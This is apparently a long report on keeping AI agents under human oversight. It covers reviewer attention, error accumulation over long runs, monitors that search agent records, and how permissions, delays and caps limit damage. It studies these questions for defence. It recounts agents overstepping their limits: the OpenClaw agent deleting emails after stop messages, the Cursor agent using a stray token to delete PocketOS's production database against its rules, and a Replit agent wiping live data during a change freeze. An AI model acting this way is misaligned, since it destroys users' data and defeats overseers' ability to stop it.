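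An overseer has the same problem during a run, with less time to solve it. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few well-chosen cues instead of everything, and one of the team's checks is an example. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. Anyone who knows how flies walk can check this plot at a glance, because a walking fly alternates its legs and one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has already gone wrong.

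But a smaller error can go unnoticed in the same plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a useful cue looks like but doesn't show that people would catch an error as it happened.

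Before a run, the team had to decide how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for handling the data. The supervisor worried that the maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that a success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. The minimal prompt made the agent's own assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

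Passi and Singh conclude that responsibility has to move from users to the companies that build and deploy agents. They want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and deployers to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. One laboratory cannot show how common these failures are, but a well-motivated team of experts there found the work hard even with the records in front of them.

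### Whether oversight is changing form

The main counterargument is that approving every action was never good oversight, and that people are replacing it with something better. Anthropic's usage records show that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Passi, who co-wrote both critical papers, has also found evidence for this view. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results. Much of this work is preventive and would not appear in a count of approvals.

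People also seem to engage more when a decision is worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single action.

The evidence on interruptions is weaker. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says Anthropic's figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and the difference is indeed small, at 9% of turns against 5%. The bigger problem is that the rate doesn't measure whether users interrupt when the agent makes an error. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 of 100 turns and the user interrupts nine turns, which Anthropic would record as 9%. The user would catch nine of the 10 errors if every interruption fell on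 one, but only about one on average if the interruptions fell at random.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to know where the errors are. They could plant errors at chosen points in realistic runs and give the same runs to new and experienced users. They would then record how many errors each group stopped before the damage became irreversible, and how often each group interrupted when nothing was wrong. The new form of oversight would be working if experienced users stopped more of the errors without interrupting much more harmless work. If they also interrupted much more harmless work, or mostly stepped in after the damage was done, their higher interruption rate would not be evidence of effective oversight.

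No study here does quite that. *Looks Fine to Me* planted errors and found that experience with agents didn't help people, which counts against the optimistic view, but its participants were judging finished code rather than watching an agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. So people can interrupt an agent at the right moment. But they were watching only one agent on one screen, and even then their attention narrowed and they often missed actions as the display changed.

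### Making better use of attention

If people can review only a small share of actions, it matters a great deal which ones they review. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate the kitchen company's agents would take 48 irreversible actions an hour, and one reviewer could check them all in 24 minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests making reversibility part of the permission decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar approach, which lets edits inside a project folder go ahead unchecked because users can review them later. But the reviewer would need a reliable way to find those 48 actions, and actions like sending the auditor's file look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps.

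Users may not be the best people to decide which actions need their approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

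People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions when the prompts came. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Yan's data do not explain why, though setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and may have welcomed.

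A third group did better. A model chose which actions to ask them about. This cut the prompts to 10, and the group still blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. So it seems possible to remove nearly half the prompts with a modest loss of protection if the selection is good, as it was here, where the model flagged all seven overreaching actions.

Batch review also saves attention. The agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all its changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. In an experiment reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people took nearly four minutes to judge one finished result. If each result covered 100 actions, a reviewer at that speed could cover 1,500 an hour, or a quarter of the kitchen company's total. But batching is safe only for work that can wait, and a mistake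 early in the batch will affect everything after it. The reviewer also has to see how the agent reached its result, or a case like the single fly will pass review again.

Summaries can help people review an agent's work, but they can also mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology company judge whether an agent's answers were correct, using either its ordinary record or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

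The summary Hossain and colleagues tested did not have this drawback. Compared with the full log, it made people's confidence a slightly better guide to whether they were right. It also seemed to reduce unsafe approvals, though after adjustment the difference could have been anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The contrast may come from where the summaries got their information. The earlier experiment's display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's own reasoning treated it as met, even if it wasn't. Hossain and colleagues' summary drew on a separate record of what the agent had done, stated what the pending action would do and left the verdict to the reviewer. This explanation is only plausible, because the studies were small and their tasks very different.

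Better evidence also takes longer to read. Reviewers with the short description worked about twice as fast as those with the linked summary. When sampling from thousands of actions, they would therefore stop at least as many unsafe ones per hour, even though they judged each one less well. The summary is worth the extra time when a reviewer has to approve a consequential action before it goes ahead.

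Mitchell and colleagues would add measures that do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one may need a rest or more training, and the company could use the misses to make its own estimate of d. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that any such measure can become a target in itself. Reviewers might get good at spotting planted errors while missing real ones.

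## What goes wrong during long unattended runs

Suppose the kitchen company gives an agent 100 separate one-step jobs, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. On average, one job goes wrong and the other 99 are fine. Now suppose the same 100 steps make up a single job, in which each step relies on the one before. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the job is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the agent is just as good at each step.

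One long run is harder to oversee than many short ones, partly because the agent has more time to lose its instructions or drift from its goal, and partly because the run leaves a record that hardly anyone can read in full.

### How errors accumulate

An agent must average no more than about one error in 950 steps to have a 90% chance of getting 100 dependent steps right, and longer runs require far greater reliability. An agent making 600 tool calls an hour, as assumed earlier, makes 4,800 calls in an eight-hour night. Even if it got 99.99% of them right, it would have only a 62% chance of finishing the night without an error.

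The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that neither the agent nor anyone else repairs them. In practice, many errors do no harm, and agents fix some of their own. Errors also cluster, as they did when the agent misread the motor count. For a given average error rate, clustering means more nights without errors, but more errors on the nights that have them.

### Ord's half-life model

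Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need for the work. The agent's chance of success is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work.

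The model also gives the longest task an agent can do at any success rate p, which is h × log₂(1/p). With a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable on its 2026 set of tasks, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes.

Ord found that the half-life model fits METR's results about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. But METR's measured 80% horizons tend to be shorter than the half-life model predicts, and the gap is large for recent AI models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. METR's own estimate was a little over one hour. For the stronger Claude Mythos, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes,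 a second-hand figure from the business professor Ethan Mollick. That is also well below the 5.2 hours that a 16-hour half-life implies.

Part of the gap comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Errors in the human times probably lower the 80% horizon too. But other reasonable curves at most double it, which would still leave it well short of the half-life model's 3.9 hours. A company that relied on the half-life model would therefore expect too few failures on the shorter jobs it is most likely to leave unattended.

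### Whether the risk falls as a run goes on

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, k, to the model, so that

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early, and the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. The change makes a large difference for an agent with a 16-hour horizon:

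| | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The new model predicts more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones. However, the 99% figures aren't very trustworthy. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new model's but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If one failure in a hundred matters, a company would have to measure reliability on its own jobs.

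When an overseer should check an agent's work depends on whether the risk really falls during a run. If it does, the checks should come soon after the start, but if the risk rises, they should become more frequent as the run goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we cannot tell from METR's curves whether the risk falls or rises, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

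For example, suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the other half it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. About 25% of all runs fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 10% of those still going fail in the third. The failure rate falls because runs on the hard tasks end early and leave a growing share of easy ones, even though no task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others shows that tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

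Another analysis, which Zhao discusses, used repeated runs of the same tasks to allow for these differences and found that the risk rises during a task. But that result depends on the further assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than they would be on their own.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested this assumption with an arithmetic exercise. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply its current number by an entry from the first list and add an entry from the second. Zhao wrote 100 exercises with 48 steps each, and made a shorter version of each by keeping only the first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each version eight times.

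One model got the first 24 steps of an exercise right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the exercise ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. The difference appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments, each of which used new exercises. The fourth used a second model and compared 48 steps with 96, and the difference was 31.5 percentage points.

Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Asking for more steps from lists of the same length made little difference. For the second model, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. These are small models doing drills, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about an agent that buys parts. But an agent's prompt also grows during a run, because each tool call adds its result. If larger models respond similarly, a step late in the night will be harder than the same step with a fresh prompt.

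### How far agents repair their own errors

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 dependent steps correctly. If it repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, that chance rises to about 90%. A company's estimate of how long an agent can run safely therefore depends heavily on how well the agent repairs its errors.

In 2025, Ord took the half-life pattern as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

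Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and they could hardly have done so without some ability to repair errors. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so an agent must notice failures and try again to finish it. If a single error ruined a task of 500 tool calls, an agent would need 99.86% accuracy on each call to succeed half the time. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed.

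Agents correct their mistakes best when something outside the model reveals them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside information. A programming agent gets that information whenever a test fails, but the kitchen company's agent gets none when it misreads the number of motors, because the database returns a plausible figure and the suppliers accept the orders. Strong results on programming tasks may therefore overstate how well agents correct mistakes in purchasing or legal work.

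### Checkpoints and smaller tasks

The company can also stop a run at set points, check the work so far and have the agent redo anything that is wrong. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour job. Splitting the job into four equal parts gives it an 84% chance of completing each one. With perfect checks after each part, the agent would do about 19 hours' worth of work on average to get the whole job right. If the company checked only at the end and restarted the job after each failure, the average would be 32 hours.

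Checks are rarely perfect. If each one catches three-quarters of failures, the finished job will be right about 83% of the time with four checks and 80% with one. On these assumptions, extra checkpoints save a lot of repeated work but barely improve the final result. The improvement would be larger if reviewers caught a greater share of errors when checking four hours of work at a time instead of 16, which seems likely. A checkpoint can also catch a bad order before other orders depend on it.

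Splitting a job works less well when its parts depend on one another. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. In a genuinely long task, later work depends on what the agent learned earlier. If a fresh agent takes over the kitchen company's orders at midnight, it needs to know why the first one rejected a supplier. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that if agents fail most often at the start of a task, each fresh agent starts at the point of highest risk. But Zhao's results suggest that a fresh agent benefits from a short prompt. The company could compare a single long-running agent with a series of fresh ones on past orders for which it already knows the right answers.

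### How agents lose their instructions

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier text with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary has to leave things out. A rule that the user gave at the start may be one sentence among thousands of lines of search results, and the summary may omit it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported an incident of this kind with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Yue had asked it to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the original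 instruction.

The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop. It carried on, and a comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), Yue could not stop it remotely and had to intervene in person.

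Accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's AI-written summary says that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says that it attempted to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain, because the compaction explanation is Yue's own. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that they had deleted all such instructions they could find but might have missed some. A lost instruction can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent the stop messages. The agent must have ignored those messages or not yet read them.

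Yue gained false confidence from the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction. A company that tries an agent on a few short jobs will learn nothing about failures that begin only when the agent's memory fills up. To find them, the company would have to run the agent past at least one compaction and then check whether the agent still follows each rule.

The harness can keep standing rules in a separate file and add them back after every summary. A rule is then much less likely to disappear, though the model still has to follow it. For serious actions, such as deletions, an approval gate is safer because the agent cannot proceed without permission, even if it has forgotten the rule.

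### How goals and constraints drift

An agent can also gradually stop following instructions it still has. Chen and colleagues list this drift among the typical failures of long tasks, along with losing track of earlier decisions and declaring half-finished work complete. Suppose the kitchen company's agent has to keep the factory supplied within budget. It spends hours comparing prices, and by the end it is choosing the cheapest supplier even when the parts will arrive too late. Each comparison looks sensible, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may not notice that the goal has changed.

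Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe similar cases from automated research, in which the work went ahead but no longer met a condition that its result depended on. In one, part of an experiment failed and the agent switched to a backup method that ran the problems one after another. The switch also changed the randomisation, so the experiment was no longer the one the user had planned. In another, examples derived from the validation data, which researchers set aside to check a model, entered the training data. The model's score then rose, but the rise was not evidence that the model had improved.

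Stronger models still have related problems. In METR's evaluation, Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. These errors of judgement could happen in a short run too, but a long run gives the agent more time to build on them.

Repeating the goal during the run may help if the agent has forgotten it, but not if the agent misunderstood it from the start. A better safeguard is to check the results against something the agent didn't choose. The kitchen company could compare delivery dates with the production schedule every few hours and find late parts even if the agent reported no problems.

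### Choices buried in the record

The morning after a long run, the buyer of an AI agent has to work out what the agent decided and why. If the agent made 4,800 tool calls overnight and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes 40 hours. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the model's context with a summary, makes this harder. To understand a decision made at 3 am, the buyer needs to know what the model could read at that moment, which may have been a summary that left out half of the evening's work.

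Sun and colleagues studied whether AI models could search such records for the user. They built AgentMonBench, a test in which a model acting as a monitor has to find consequential choices that a user would want to check. The test covers only software engineering and has three parts of 100 examples each.

In the first part, the researchers took complete software projects and deleted four or five requirements from each project's detailed task description. The monitor had to find behavior in the code that the description no longer specified, such as how to score unanswered questions in an exam. In the second part, they left the description intact and changed the code in five ways that contradicted it. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones. Every change passed the project's existing tests, so the monitor could not rely on a failed test to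 find it.

The third part is closest to the buyer's problem. It uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents in which the programmer objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut each record off just before the objection. The monitor then had to describe the choice the programmer was about to object to and point to the evidence for it. In one session, the agent's clean-up of old files risked deleting data the programmer wanted to keep.

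Eight models served as monitors in the test. In the third part, two other AI models scored how well each monitor's description matched the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.518. The best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions. They did better at explaining the hidden code changes in the second part, where the top score was 0.730.

The monitors did worse on longer records. Across three of the models, the share of sessions in which the monitor found correct evidence fell from 66.7% for the shortest third of records to 42.2% for the longest. Grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed it, before the monitor read the record, raised the figure for the longest records by 10.8 points, to about 53%. Longer sessions may also contain subtler choices, so length may not account for the whole decline.

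These scores may understate what current models can do, because at least seven of the eight ran with reasoning switched off or set low. But in other ways the test is easier than real oversight. Each session in the third part contained exactly one choice to find, whereas a real overnight run may contain twenty or none. The researchers could also include only choices that a user had eventually noticed. Choices that nobody notices may be harder to find, and they matter most to an overseer.

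An agent may find it easier to raise a choice at the time it makes it. Sun and colleagues added reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex checked before starting whether the instructions left an important choice open, when it changed its plan whether the user needed to know, and at the end whether the evidence supported its conclusions. They tested this on five research tasks based on problems that other researchers had documented. Codex reported the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them.

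In one task, the instructions asked for both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds) but didn't say which mattered more. Codex stopped to ask, and the user chose accuracy. In another, Codex had tested a connection to an outside service using saved replies, and it now disclosed that it had never contacted the service. Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often this works, or how often the agent would interrupt people over trivial choices. But a user can answer a question like the first one in a few seconds, while finding a choice that Codex had made without asking could mean reading the whole night's record the next morning.

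## How powerful tools shorten the time left to intervene

An agent's tools largely determine how much a buyer can still correct the next morning. Software can send fifty orders while a person fills in one form. An agent with a password can do whatever that password allows, including things nobody intended when they issued it. Tools also let an agent make payments and delete data, and those effects remain after it stops.

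### How much an agent does before someone stops it

A simple formula gives the exposure, meaning how much an agent can do before someone stops it:

actions taken before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls a minute and somebody checks on it every hour. If it goes wrong just after a check, it makes 600 more calls before anyone notices. An alarm that lets someone stop the agent within two minutes would limit that to 20.

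The time it takes to stop an AI system matters even when someone notices a problem quickly, as it did when Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw remotely. A system that takes 10 actions a minute will take another 30 during a three-minute delay.

The action rate can also be far higher than 10 a minute. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed, or about 466 a second. An alarm raised after two minutes would have come after the last file was deleted. One command can delete a whole folder, so counting tool calls may badly understate how much damage an agent can do. If a single call can do all the damage, a safeguard has to work before the call or make its effect reversible.

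### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

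The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. An approval gate would have made it wait, but the person approving the command would still have had to understand it.

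To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. If PocketOS had kept its tokens somewhere the agent could not read, the attempt would have failed.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume. Crane says Railway gave no warning about the broad access and offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

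The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Separate accounts for the two environments, with no shared tokens, would have confined the mistake to staging.

Railway then deleted the data immediately. Its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route the agent used did not. The same delay on that route would have saved the data, and Railway has since added it, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

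The backups disappeared with the volume. Crane says Railway stored them in the same place, and the most recent copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Backups that the token could not delete would have let PocketOS restore its data at once. Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But by then PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday handing over cars without their recent booking records.

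Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, while Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report included no reply from either. PocketOS's written rules worked only if the agent obeyed them, and Railway's 48-hour delay covered only some of the ways to delete a volume. Crane told Aquino that the deletion took nine seconds and happened while he was at the computer, so watching closely would not have helped.

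### What a stop button leaves behind

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let overseers halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this naive for agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the agent or reverse its actions. Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. If the kitchen company's agent has cancelled one steel contract but not yet signed the next, stopping it leaves the factory without steel.

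An operator rolling back an agent can always restore what the model knew by cutting back the text it reads, but can only partly restore the outside world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rollback therefore needs a saved checkpoint and a compensating action for each effect that has already occurred. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and that the ability to undo outside effects was even rarer.

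*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change.

An email can't be undone once the recipient has read it, even if the sender deletes it. Removing published data may not undo its release either, because readers may have copied it. Getting a payment back usually takes the cooperation of the recipient or a bank, and a supplier may already have cut the steel for an order. When an agent passes a task to another agent, stopping the first does not necessarily stop the second, which may run on another company's computers. Somebody has to find and stop every agent in the chain, and those still running can do more harm in the meantime.

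Undoing an action can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit text files, then made further edits themselves. Restoring the original files erased the later edits in all eight cases. A method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. Similarly, if the kitchen company restored last night's stock database, it would lose the record of this morning's deliveries.

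Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how well people can recover from them. The examples here are from the kitchen company:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the number of motors in stock | Let the agent act |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft that has a saved copy | Let it act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Placing an order with a small, fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
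| Hard to recover | Changing who can log in to the ordering system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending one supplier's secret prices to another | Never let the agent act on its own authority |

The PocketOS deletion turned out to be hard to recover from rather than irreversible, because Railway's staff could restore the data, though PocketOS could not. The classes do not measure harm, and an order that the company can cancel for a known fee may still be very expensive.

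### Narrowing an agent's permissions

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its current task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to apply it. The kitchen company could hide the payment tool from an agent that only compares prices. For an agent that does pay suppliers, the company could allow the tool only at the payment step, limit who can be paid and how much, and remove bank details from the results the model reads. If that agent passes work to another, the second agent should get only the access its part requires.

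*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody has issued, however capable it becomes, which is a strong reason to limit access instead of relying on instructions. But the PocketOS agent found a token that the company had issued for another purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks cloud platforms to provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. It also recommends rate limits, which would reduce exposure by slowing the agent down.

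Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. The researchers made the less powerful tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the weaker ones.

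OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool in fewer than 10% of tasks, mostly after weaker tools had failed. It did so immediately in five tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful tool after meeting an obstacle. Prompt instructions gave only limited protection once tools began to fail, so a company should not rely on such instructions to keep an agent within its permissions.

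Checking permissions takes little computing time. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs outside the model, checks every action and blocks anything the rules do not explicitly allow. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so the checks would add less than 48 seconds to a night of 4,800 calls.

The larger burden is writing the rules and dealing with the legitimate actions they block. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that this is hard for general-purpose agents, which receive varied tasks in ordinary language and choose tools across several systems as they go. People may respond by loosening the rules. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that gradually relaxed confirmation requirements until an agent had far more authority than in the cautious pilot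 its controls were designed for.

### Test environments, delays, approvals and caps

A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. But the company has to maintain a second system, and the test data may be too simple to reveal problems, as Yue's small test inbox was. The separation also has to be enforced technically. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The agent could evidently still change the live database during the freeze.

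Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. With a delay, the exposure formula becomes

actions that take effect = action rate × (time to notice + time to stop − delay)

with a minimum of zero. If the kitchen company holds every order for two hours, and somebody checks hourly and can cancel the waiting orders within a few minutes, no bad order need reach a supplier. But a supplier may raise its price or sell out in those two hours, and a delay helps only if somebody looks before it ends. Railway's 48 hours would run out during a long weekend.

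Under two-person approval, an action goes ahead only if two people agree. If two reviewers as good as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made independent mistakes, both would approve only about 6% of unsafe requests, but at least one would reject about 26% of harmless ones. The same misleading request may fool both reviewers, so the protection would probably be weaker. The company also pays for twice as much review. Crane adds that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests sending it by text message or email, which works only if the agent cannot read those messages.

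Spending caps limit the loss without requiring anyone to notice a problem. An agent can place many orders that each fall under a per-order cap, so the company also needs a daily cap on total spending by all its agents. Ten agents with separate limits of €5,000 a day could spend €50,000 a day between them. A tight cap will block some legitimate large orders, and payment caps don't prevent an agent from leaking data or agreeing to a contract that becomes expensive later.

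### Reviewing only irreversible actions

One person could review all of the kitchen company's irreversible actions, but a much larger company would need many reviewers. If its agents make 10 million tool calls a day and Anthropic's figure of 0.8% holds, 80,000 of those calls would be irreversible. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 667 hours, or a full working day for 84 people. Reviewing all 10 million would take more than 83,000 hours.

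However, the workload depends heavily on which actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to records of agents doing harmless test tasks, requiring approval for any action classed as compensable, hard to recover or irreversible. That would have meant reviewing 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. At that rate, 10 million calls would require about 18,000 hours of review a day. The tests probably contain more bookings and other consequential actions than ordinary use does, but they show how quickly the saving in review time shrinks when a company also reviews actions that are difficult or expensive to reverse.

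If the software that sorts the actions wrongly labelled 1% of the reversible ones as irreversible, it would add about 99,000 actions a day to the review queue and more than double the reviewers' work. If it also missed 10% of the irreversible actions, 8,000 a day would go ahead unreviewed.

Sorting them is difficult even for people. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and agreed with the project's own draft labels on only 75. Most of the other ratings were more cautious than the labels. The right label can also depend on circumstances that aren't clear from the tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with an unsaved form and reopened it, the text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

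Reviewers would also miss some of the harmful actions that reached them. If 80 of the 80,000 were harmful, reviewers as good as Hossain and colleagues' best group would approve about 19. Reviewers who did only as well as the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment would approve about 69.

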